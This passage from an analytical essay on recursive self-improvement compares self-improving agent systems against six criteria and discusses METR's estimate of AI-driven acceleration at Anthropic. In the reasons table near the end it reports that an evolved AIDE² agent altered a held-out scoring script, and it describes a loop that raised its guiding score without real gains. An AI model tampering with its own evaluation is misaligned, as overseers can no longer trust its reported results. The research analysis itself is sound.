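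These projections deserve little trust because they use only four terms and depend heavily on the last one. If the updated improver's last gain were 2.4 points, the ratio would be 0.69 and the later gains would total 5.4 points. If it were 0.4, they would total 0.2. The score also has an upper limit. An improver with constant skill that fixed 42% of the remaining failures in every term would show gains that were each 0.58 times the previous one. The gains alone could not distinguish it from an improver whose skill was declining.

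The updated improver's lead over the original shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, although the ratio of its gain to the original's rose from about 1.5 to 2. This falls short of the evidence for compounding that Chen, Zhu and Zheng require, because the lead in points did not grow and the ratio compares two small numbers.

Another system, ECG-RSI, gained 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on external evaluation over three rounds, so the first round brought 79% of the total. The ratio of each gain to the previous one fell from 0.23 to 0.13. Extrapolating from the first two rounds at a constant ratio would have predicted 0.69 points for the third, nearly twice the real gain. DataFoundry did best after two rounds and then got worse.

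A loop can also lose earlier gains. In RSIBench-Data, where agents control part of the process for training a model, 78.26% of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower one. That percentage matches 18 of 23 searches, so the sample may be small. Some of the drop probably occurred because the best scores were partly luck, and a system that saves earlier versions can still return its best one.

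The Darwin Gödel Machine's curve shows the best score so far, so it can only rise or stay flat. It rose in steps, and the best agent descended from one created at iteration 56, so the search was still finding better agents in the last 24 of its 80 iterations. A curve like this gives no reliable ratio between successive gains, because most iterations don't raise the best score and a single edit can raise it by several points.

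### Cost per cycle

Gains per cycle are a poor measure of returns if later cycles cost more. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests promising agents on more tasks. Testing costs about $350 for 60 tasks, so an agent that fails the first ten tasks costs roughly $60 to test, and one that reaches all 200 costs nearly $1,200. Each iteration probably becomes more expensive as the search finds more good agents, so a plot against iterations makes the later returns look better than a plot against dollars would.

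Tan and colleagues deal with cost more directly by fixing the budget and using an objective that subtracts the cost of the changes from the gain. But two terms with the same budget can use different amounts of it, so researchers would have to divide each gain by the amount actually used to compare the terms' returns.

Changes also differ in when they use compute. In MetaRSI, a scaffold edit takes little compute to make, but any text it adds to the prompt must be processed on every later task. Training the model takes more compute at first but adds none to each task. Each successful change also makes the old records of failures out of date, because they came from a system that no longer exists. The next cycle must run new attempts before it can diagnose anything, even if the remaining improvements are small.

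### Whether ceilings explain the flattening

Gains may shrink because agents approach a benchmark's maximum score, and most loops work on tasks that have one. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% used a target that a program can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. An agent can reach the top score on such a benchmark and still be unable to do much of the underlying work. Across six pairs of benchmarks, scores were 35 to 83 points lower on the one that resembled professional practice than on the one that tested recall. Most of those comparisons used different systems for the two scores, so the size of the gap is approximate.

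The base model may have limited the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench. The system ended at 50%, well short of the benchmark's maximum, and the same scaffold reached 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the search had never used that model. In *Hyperagents*, after 200 iterations on a new task, runs that began with experienced improvers finished only slightly ahead of runs that began with the initial one. Both may have been approaching the same limit, with the better improver getting there sooner.

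Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the latest improver a new, weak starting system. If it still produced large gains, the flattening came from the system it had been working on. They could also replace the base model and see whether the gains returned. The results would matter for the explosive claim, because an improver that is still effective could resume fast progress with a better model, but would then depend on a supply of better models.

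### Anthropic's yardstick

In a laboratory, a cycle can take months and involve many people, so researchers usually measure how fast they progress over a period. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI that was "not yet" a doubling. A private version gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

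In September, Anthropic again found that it had not reached a sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The true figure could therefore be above or below 2. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, it asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but it did not try to verify compliance with any company threshold.

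METR was less comfortable with the August judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

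### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published its own estimate on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked on the study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

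The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Using models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for that difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

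Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls this share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025.

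AI mostly worked as an assistant to Anthropic's researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

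Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are believable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

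METR also warns that the benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate real improvement. It adds that growth during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that companies train models specifically to produce answers a program can verify, so gains on such tasks may not extend to the judgment that research needs. He cites an experiment in which agents could do the engineering for open research questions but did not change course when an approach failed. METR notes that its estimate could also be too low, because automating more research tasks might speed up progress further.

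### What the different speedups measure

The estimates range from 1.4 to 12, largely because they measure different things:

| What the estimate measures | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Polls of Anthropic staff |
| Lines of code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Output per researcher, inferred from the lines of code | More than 2 times | METR staff |
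| Growth of Anthropic's index, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card |
| Growth of Anthropic's index, with those models | 1.9 times | METR |
| Growth of the index across all developers | 1.4 times | METR |

The staff polls are the weakest evidence. METR points out that the polls were informal and employees answered them quickly, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) also criticized the sample size and wording, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

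Anthropic says its code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. In a July staff note, METR (2026) calculated that if quality had stayed the same and researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, one standard economic model would imply that output per researcher rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Even 2.8 times as much research labor would make overall AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast, by a rough calculation. In the growth law, with *λ* at 0.75, that much labor makes software progress about 2.2 times as fast. But progress also comes from more computing power, which does not grow faster just because researchers work faster. The estimate of 1.5 assumes that the index follows the logarithm of effective computing and that the yearly growth factors from Genewein and colleagues apply (3.75 from more and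 better hardware and 3 from better algorithms). An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with a much smaller increase in the pace of capability gains. By the same calculation, METR's estimate of 1.9 would require software progress to be about three times as fast as before.

Anthropic's "not yet" and METR's "about twice" conflict less than they appear to. METR's figure covers the whole acceleration, while Anthropic's yardstick includes only the part due to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, just short of a doubling. If the pace rose to 3 with the same share due to AI, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6. The baseline years included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. METR's data are also newer and include models that Anthropic had not released.

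There is still disagreement about whether Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the company's safety policy and concluded that it already had, according to thezvi. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the evidence doesn't support a confident answer either way.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI development already contains feedback loops, but that they are not yet self-sustaining. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that does not show the acceleration is self-sustaining, because it would then have to continue with no growth in compute at all.

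The MetaRSI series and METR's estimate therefore provide evidence on different parts of the sixth condition. MetaRSI's gains show how returns fell across successive terms with a single system and a fixed budget. METR compares two periods at a company that can buy more computers and hire more people, and its index measures capability but not the resources used for each gain. A laboratory's pace could double even if the same amount of research brought smaller gains than before, as long as AI supplied enough additional research.

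It would also be hard to see a loop cross the threshold in benchmark data. Burtsev derives how fast an extra gain in capability grows once the reproduction number R is slightly above 1:

**growth rate ≈ *h* × (R − 1) / (1 + *h* × R × *τ*)**

Here *h* is how quickly research is getting harder at the current pace, and *τ* is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. Suppose research gets twice as hard every year (*h* ≈ 0.69), improvements take half a year to lead to better research, and R is 1.1. An extra gain then grows by about 5% a year and takes roughly 14 years to double. Burtsev concludes that researchers need to estimate the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty over several development cycles, because they cannot get either from the slope of a benchmark curve.

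Public information about those cycles is thin. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. These dates do not show how much each model helped to build the next, and because training runs can overlap, the short gaps do not necessarily mean a fast cycle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's evaluation of publicly available models, reports that the models themselves are also becoming harder to measure.

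## The agents scored against the criteria

The six conditions become a rubric once each has a requirement that a reader can check in a published paper:

| Condition | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Later cycles run on the edited system | The edits stay in something the system reuses, but the part that makes edits stays the same | The edits go into a separate product |
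| Real gain | The final version beats the first on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and the same computing allowance | The final version scores higher, but selection used some of the tasks, or the allowances differ | A held-out test finds no gain |
| Better improver | A later improver wins a swap test at equal budget, working on the system itself | A favorable comparison lacks one of those features | The improver cannot change, or it loses the swap test |
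| General gains | What the loop produced, once frozen, also helps in a different kind of work | It helps with new benchmarks, languages or models in the same kind of work | A transfer test finds no gain |
| Independence from human selection | No person proposes, accepts or repairs edits during a run | People redirect the search between runs | People choose the edits |
| Returns per cycle | The audited gain per unit of cost holds up over at least three cycles in a row | Gains hold up, but the developers did not record the cost | Audited gains shrink |

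A cell counts as "not tested" if the developers report no experiment that could settle it, however likely a good result might be.

### The scores

The scores follow the codes that Chen, Zhu and Zheng assigned in their audit, where those codes apply. The codes do not cover transfer to other kinds of work or human help during a run, so AIDE² has a dash in two cells. The audit also did not code the Huxley–Gödel Machine, so its row is based on its design and on a rerun by Liu and colleagues, who built the Mendel Gödel Machine.

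| System | Lasting change | Real gain | Better improver | General gains | Independence | Returns per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not tested |
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024) | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Met | Not tested |
| Gödel Agent (2024) | Met | Met | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Not tested |
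| SICA (2025) | Met | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Not tested |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Not met | Partly met | Not tested | Not tested | Partly met | Not tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not tested |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) | Met | – | Not tested | Not met | Met | – |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Met | Not tested |
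| MetaRSI (2026) | Met | Met | Met | Not tested | Met | Not met |
| AIDE² (2026) | Met | Partly met | Inconclusive | – | – | Not tested |

Two of the three systems from 2026 fully meet the improver condition, and none of the seven older ones do. The returns column has only one measured entry, which is also from 2026 and is negative.

Many of these cells are open to dispute. The reasons for the scores are:

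| System and condition | Reason for the score |
|---|---|
| STOP, general gains | A later improver beat the seed improver on five new tasks, by as much as 75.1% to 21.2% on logic formulas and as little as 22.1% to 20.6% on an assignment problem, but all five were small algorithmic problems. |
| STOP, returns | Held-out scores rose over the first three rounds, but the paper does not give the cost of each round. |
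| Automated Design, lasting change | The archive of designs influences later proposals, but the meta-agent that writes them stays the same. |
| Automated Design, real gain | The search used separate validation questions, but the comparison with other agents did not establish equal cost. |
| Automated Design, general gains | The researchers moved discovered agents to new settings but chose which ones to move by their test accuracy. |
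| Gödel Agent, real gain | Only the version restricted to GPT-3.5 counts, because the unrestricted one switched to a stronger model. |
| Gödel Agent, better improver | The paper compares it with Meta Agent Search, a different method that ran at a different cost. |
| SICA, real gain | All its scores come from the benchmarks that selected its versions. |
| AlphaEvolve, real gain | Its main results come from the evaluators that guided the search, although it also beat a baseline with an equal budget. |
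| AlphaEvolve, better improver | The audit records a matched comparison involving the improver, but not between an earlier and a later one. |
| AlphaEvolve, independence | The search runs automatically, but users may spend months revising what it searches for. |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, real gain | Its SWE-bench agent also improved on Polyglot, which it had never seen, but the final agent makes several attempts per task. |
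| Darwin Gödel Machine, general gains | Gains carried over to other languages and models, but the unadapted method scored 0.0 outside coding. |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine, better improver | It selects agents by their descendants' scores, which favors good improvers but does not compare two from the same start. |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine, general gains | In the rerun, its agent lost 3.4 points on one new benchmark and gained 1.6 on another. |
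| Hyperagents, real gain | The starting agent scored zero on papers because of its answer format, and the final agents may use more computing. |
| Hyperagents, better improver | Both improvers could make 50 new agents, although the computing they used may have differed. |
| MetaRSI, better improver | The updated improver won by 2.3 points at an equal budget, but from only one starting system. |
| MetaRSI, independence | The target model played every role, although the design allows a person to take over any of the control roles. |
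| MetaRSI, returns | The updated improver's gains shrank in later terms, though a ceiling on the score could cause the same fall. |
| AIDE², real gain | The test used held-out tasks and a matched baseline, but an evolved agent altered a held-out scoring script. |
| AIDE², better improver | The discovered and human-designed improvers finished almost level after three runs each. |

### Whether STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine have better improvers

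Chen, Zhu and Zheng record a swap test with a matched budget for only one of the older systems, STOP. Its later improvers won the test with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The results with the weaker models are not a good reason to lower STOP's score, because a system could then score higher just because its developers had tried only one model.

STOP only partly meets the condition. Its improver program improves itself, but in the swap test the improvers worked on solutions to puzzles. Zelikman and colleagues expected a program that improves solutions well to be more likely to improve itself well. They list as a limitation that their score measures an improver's quality only indirectly.

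Runs with GPT-3.5 show that skill at improving puzzle solutions can differ from skill at improving the improver itself. The model sometimes proposed changing random strings in a program, with a low probability of changing each line. This did little harm to the short puzzle solutions but damaged the longer improver. A direct test would give the seed improver and a later improver copies of the seed improver's code, then compare the improvers they wrote.

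Some of the later improvers' advantage could also come from using more of their allowance, since improvers with the same cap on calls can make different numbers of calls. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a simple improver that made as many calls as it could, kept the best answer and repeated this until the budget ran out. It scored 64.2% on the parity puzzle, compared with about 61% for the seed improver.

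The improver in the Darwin Gödel Machine does work on agents, but its developers ran no swap test on its coding agents. Their evidence is that the full system outperformed a version with a frozen improver. Zhang and colleagues report that the frozen version improved early and then quickly leveled off. This could be because later gains required a better improver, or because the frozen run got stuck with agents that were hard to improve.

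The researchers support this evidence by arguing that coding and self-editing are one skill, but one of their results casts doubt on how well that argument applies to Polyglot. After the Polyglot search, they ran the initial and final scaffolds on the full benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had edited the agents, instead of o3-mini. The initial scaffold solved 32.0% of the tasks and the final one 33.3%, a difference of about three tasks out of 225. If coding scores measure editing skill, the combination of scaffold and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that edited the agents had barely improved at editing.

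Yet on the 50 search tasks, the full system beat the frozen one by 10 points. The new scaffold may help Claude edit agents in ways that Polyglot does not measure, or the two runs may have differed for another reason. SWE-bench supports the argument better because the same model solved the tasks and edited the agents. These results justify "partly met" but not "met".

A swap test would not be prohibitively expensive. If the first and last SWE-bench agents each made 20 edits to copies of the same starting agent, testing the 40 edited agents on 60 tasks each, at about $350 per agent, would cost about $14,000. The original run cost about $22,000. A reliable answer would cost more because it would need several repetitions and a final test on held-out tasks. The researchers said they would release the code and the complete archive of agents, so another group could run the test if the original models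 were still available.

### What counts as AlphaEvolve itself

AlphaEvolve's score for lasting change depends on what counts as part of the system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng face the same question in their audit. Of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 52 change the system that runs the loop, 25 change a component the system later uses, and 13 improve a separate target.

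For AlphaEvolve, the possible boundaries give these results:

- **The search program alone.** AlphaEvolve edits its users' programs, so the condition is not met. The table uses this boundary.
- **The search program and its base model.** A faster matrix routine changes how Google trains a model. The condition would be partly met if AlphaEvolve later ran on a model trained with that routine.
- **Google as a whole.** The company found a better routine with its own tool and can use it in later work, so the condition is met.

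Widening the boundary to include all of Google makes AlphaEvolve's work count as a change to the system itself, but it also lowers the independence score from "partly met" to "not met", because Google's engineers choose the problems, write the evaluators and decide which results to install. AlphaEvolve does not fully meet both conditions under any boundary. This is a reason to judge it as a contributor to a laboratory's feedback loop, alongside the evidence on how fast laboratories progress, rather than as a self-rewriting agent.

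### Which systems earn the label

All ten systems qualify under the loose definition, which requires only that AI help develop AI. AlphaEvolve is one of the clearest cases because its matrix routine speeds up the training of language models.

Some middle definitions require only that a system change its improver and then use the changed version. STOP, Gödel Agent, SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and MetaRSI meet this requirement. AIDE² also meets it if its discovered agent takes over the outer loop, as it did in the swap test. The classifications of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are disputed. Gong and colleagues do not accept SICA's benchmark gains as evidence of recursion. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, but not the Darwin Gödel Machine, with an editable procedure for making modifications.

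If the definition also requires the improver to get better, only Hyperagents and MetaRSI clearly qualify. STOP has a weaker claim when it runs on GPT-4. The Darwin Gödel Machine may well qualify too, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of these swap tests checks whether what an improver has learned makes it better at improving itself, which *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also requires. In the Hyperagents test, for example, the improver worked on task agents and could not change itself.

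No system in the table meets a strict definition. Anthropic's definition rules out human help. Of the ten loops, only MetaRSI's retrains the model that runs it, and people still chose its benchmarks and built its evaluator. The open-ended kind of recursion in the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu also requires a system to change its own criteria. SICA wrote two of its four benchmarks, but people wrote the formula that turned the results into a score.

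### What the developers say about the label

STOP's subtitle is "Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation", but Zelikman and colleagues write in the abstract that "this is not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model does not change. They add that earlier theorists assumed a system could refine every part of its own code. By their standard, none of the agents that change only a scaffold qualify, even those that pass a swap test. The middle definitions are more lenient about what must change, but some are stricter about evidence because they require the improver to get better.

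Zhang and colleagues were also cautious in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. They used "self-improving" in the title but called the system a step toward AI that can "improve recursively". In *Hyperagents*, the team later called the same system a practical example of recursive self-improvement in coding.

Two other papers decline the label outright, according to Chen, Zhu and Zheng:

- **Frontis-MA1** is a model trained to do machine-learning engineering. Its title says "towards" recursive self-improvement, and its developers state that it does not yet achieve it. The audit records a swap test with a matched budget for this paper, which is more than most papers that claim a better improver can offer.
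- **A-Evolve-Training** automates the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model. It used a public leaderboard to guide its loop. The score that guided development reached record highs, but the external score it was meant to improve did not move. Its developers do not treat the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

Other papers use the label more freely. Architect Labs' paper on Redwood, an AI-designed chip, presents an example as an early demonstration of recursive self-improvement without measuring the loop. HELIX's title describes the joint evolution of a model and its scaffold, but its developers acknowledge in the limitations that they did not train an updated model. Tan and colleagues put "recursive self-improvement" in MetaRSI's title and support it with a swap test. Their subtitle ends with "Every Domain", but they tested the system on code and science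 questions with fixed answers and present work in open-ended domains as the next goal.

Of the 90 studies in the audit that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 68 use the phrase in the title. Of those, 22% audited two or more reruns of the loop, the same share as among all 90, so the phrase in a title is a poor guide to the evidence. The label has also spread quickly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's search found 16 records from the first half of 2026 and 55 from the first 17 days of October.

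### Two objections to the table

An untested condition is not a failed one, and 17 of the table's 60 cells are "not tested". Four of those are SICA's, and a proper experiment might show that it makes real, general gains and becomes a better improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng likewise treat an unreported control as absent, not as failed. The table is therefore a reason not to call SICA recursive, but it is not evidence that SICA isn't.

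We also can't assume that an agent would probably pass a condition it hasn't been tested on. The Huxley–Gödel Machine's large gain on its search tasks looked sound until Liu and colleagues tested its agent on other benchmarks. Developers who call a system recursively self-improving should supply the evidence. For the same reason, AIDE²'s inconclusive result is more useful than no result.

**A system can meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one, so the results should not be added up.** For example, a later improver may beat an earlier one from the same start even though the scores in the original run never rose. A total would also depend on how much a partial result counts. If "met" counts as one point and "partly met" as zero, Gödel Agent leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by 3 to 2. If "partly met" counts as half a point, the Darwin Gödel Machine leads by 3.5 to 3 on the same evidence.

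Chen, Zhu and Zheng's summary scale, which runs from E0 to E4, has the same problem. AIDE² is only at E2, despite its matched swap test, because its researchers did not audit successive rounds or repeated runs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine reaches E4 with a comparison between changing and frozen evaluators, which does not test whether its improver got better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use the scale only as a summary and base their main analysis on the evidence for each claim. Readers can use the table the same way. Whether a system is recursive depends on the first three columns, so good scores in the other columns cannot make up for a missing improver gain.
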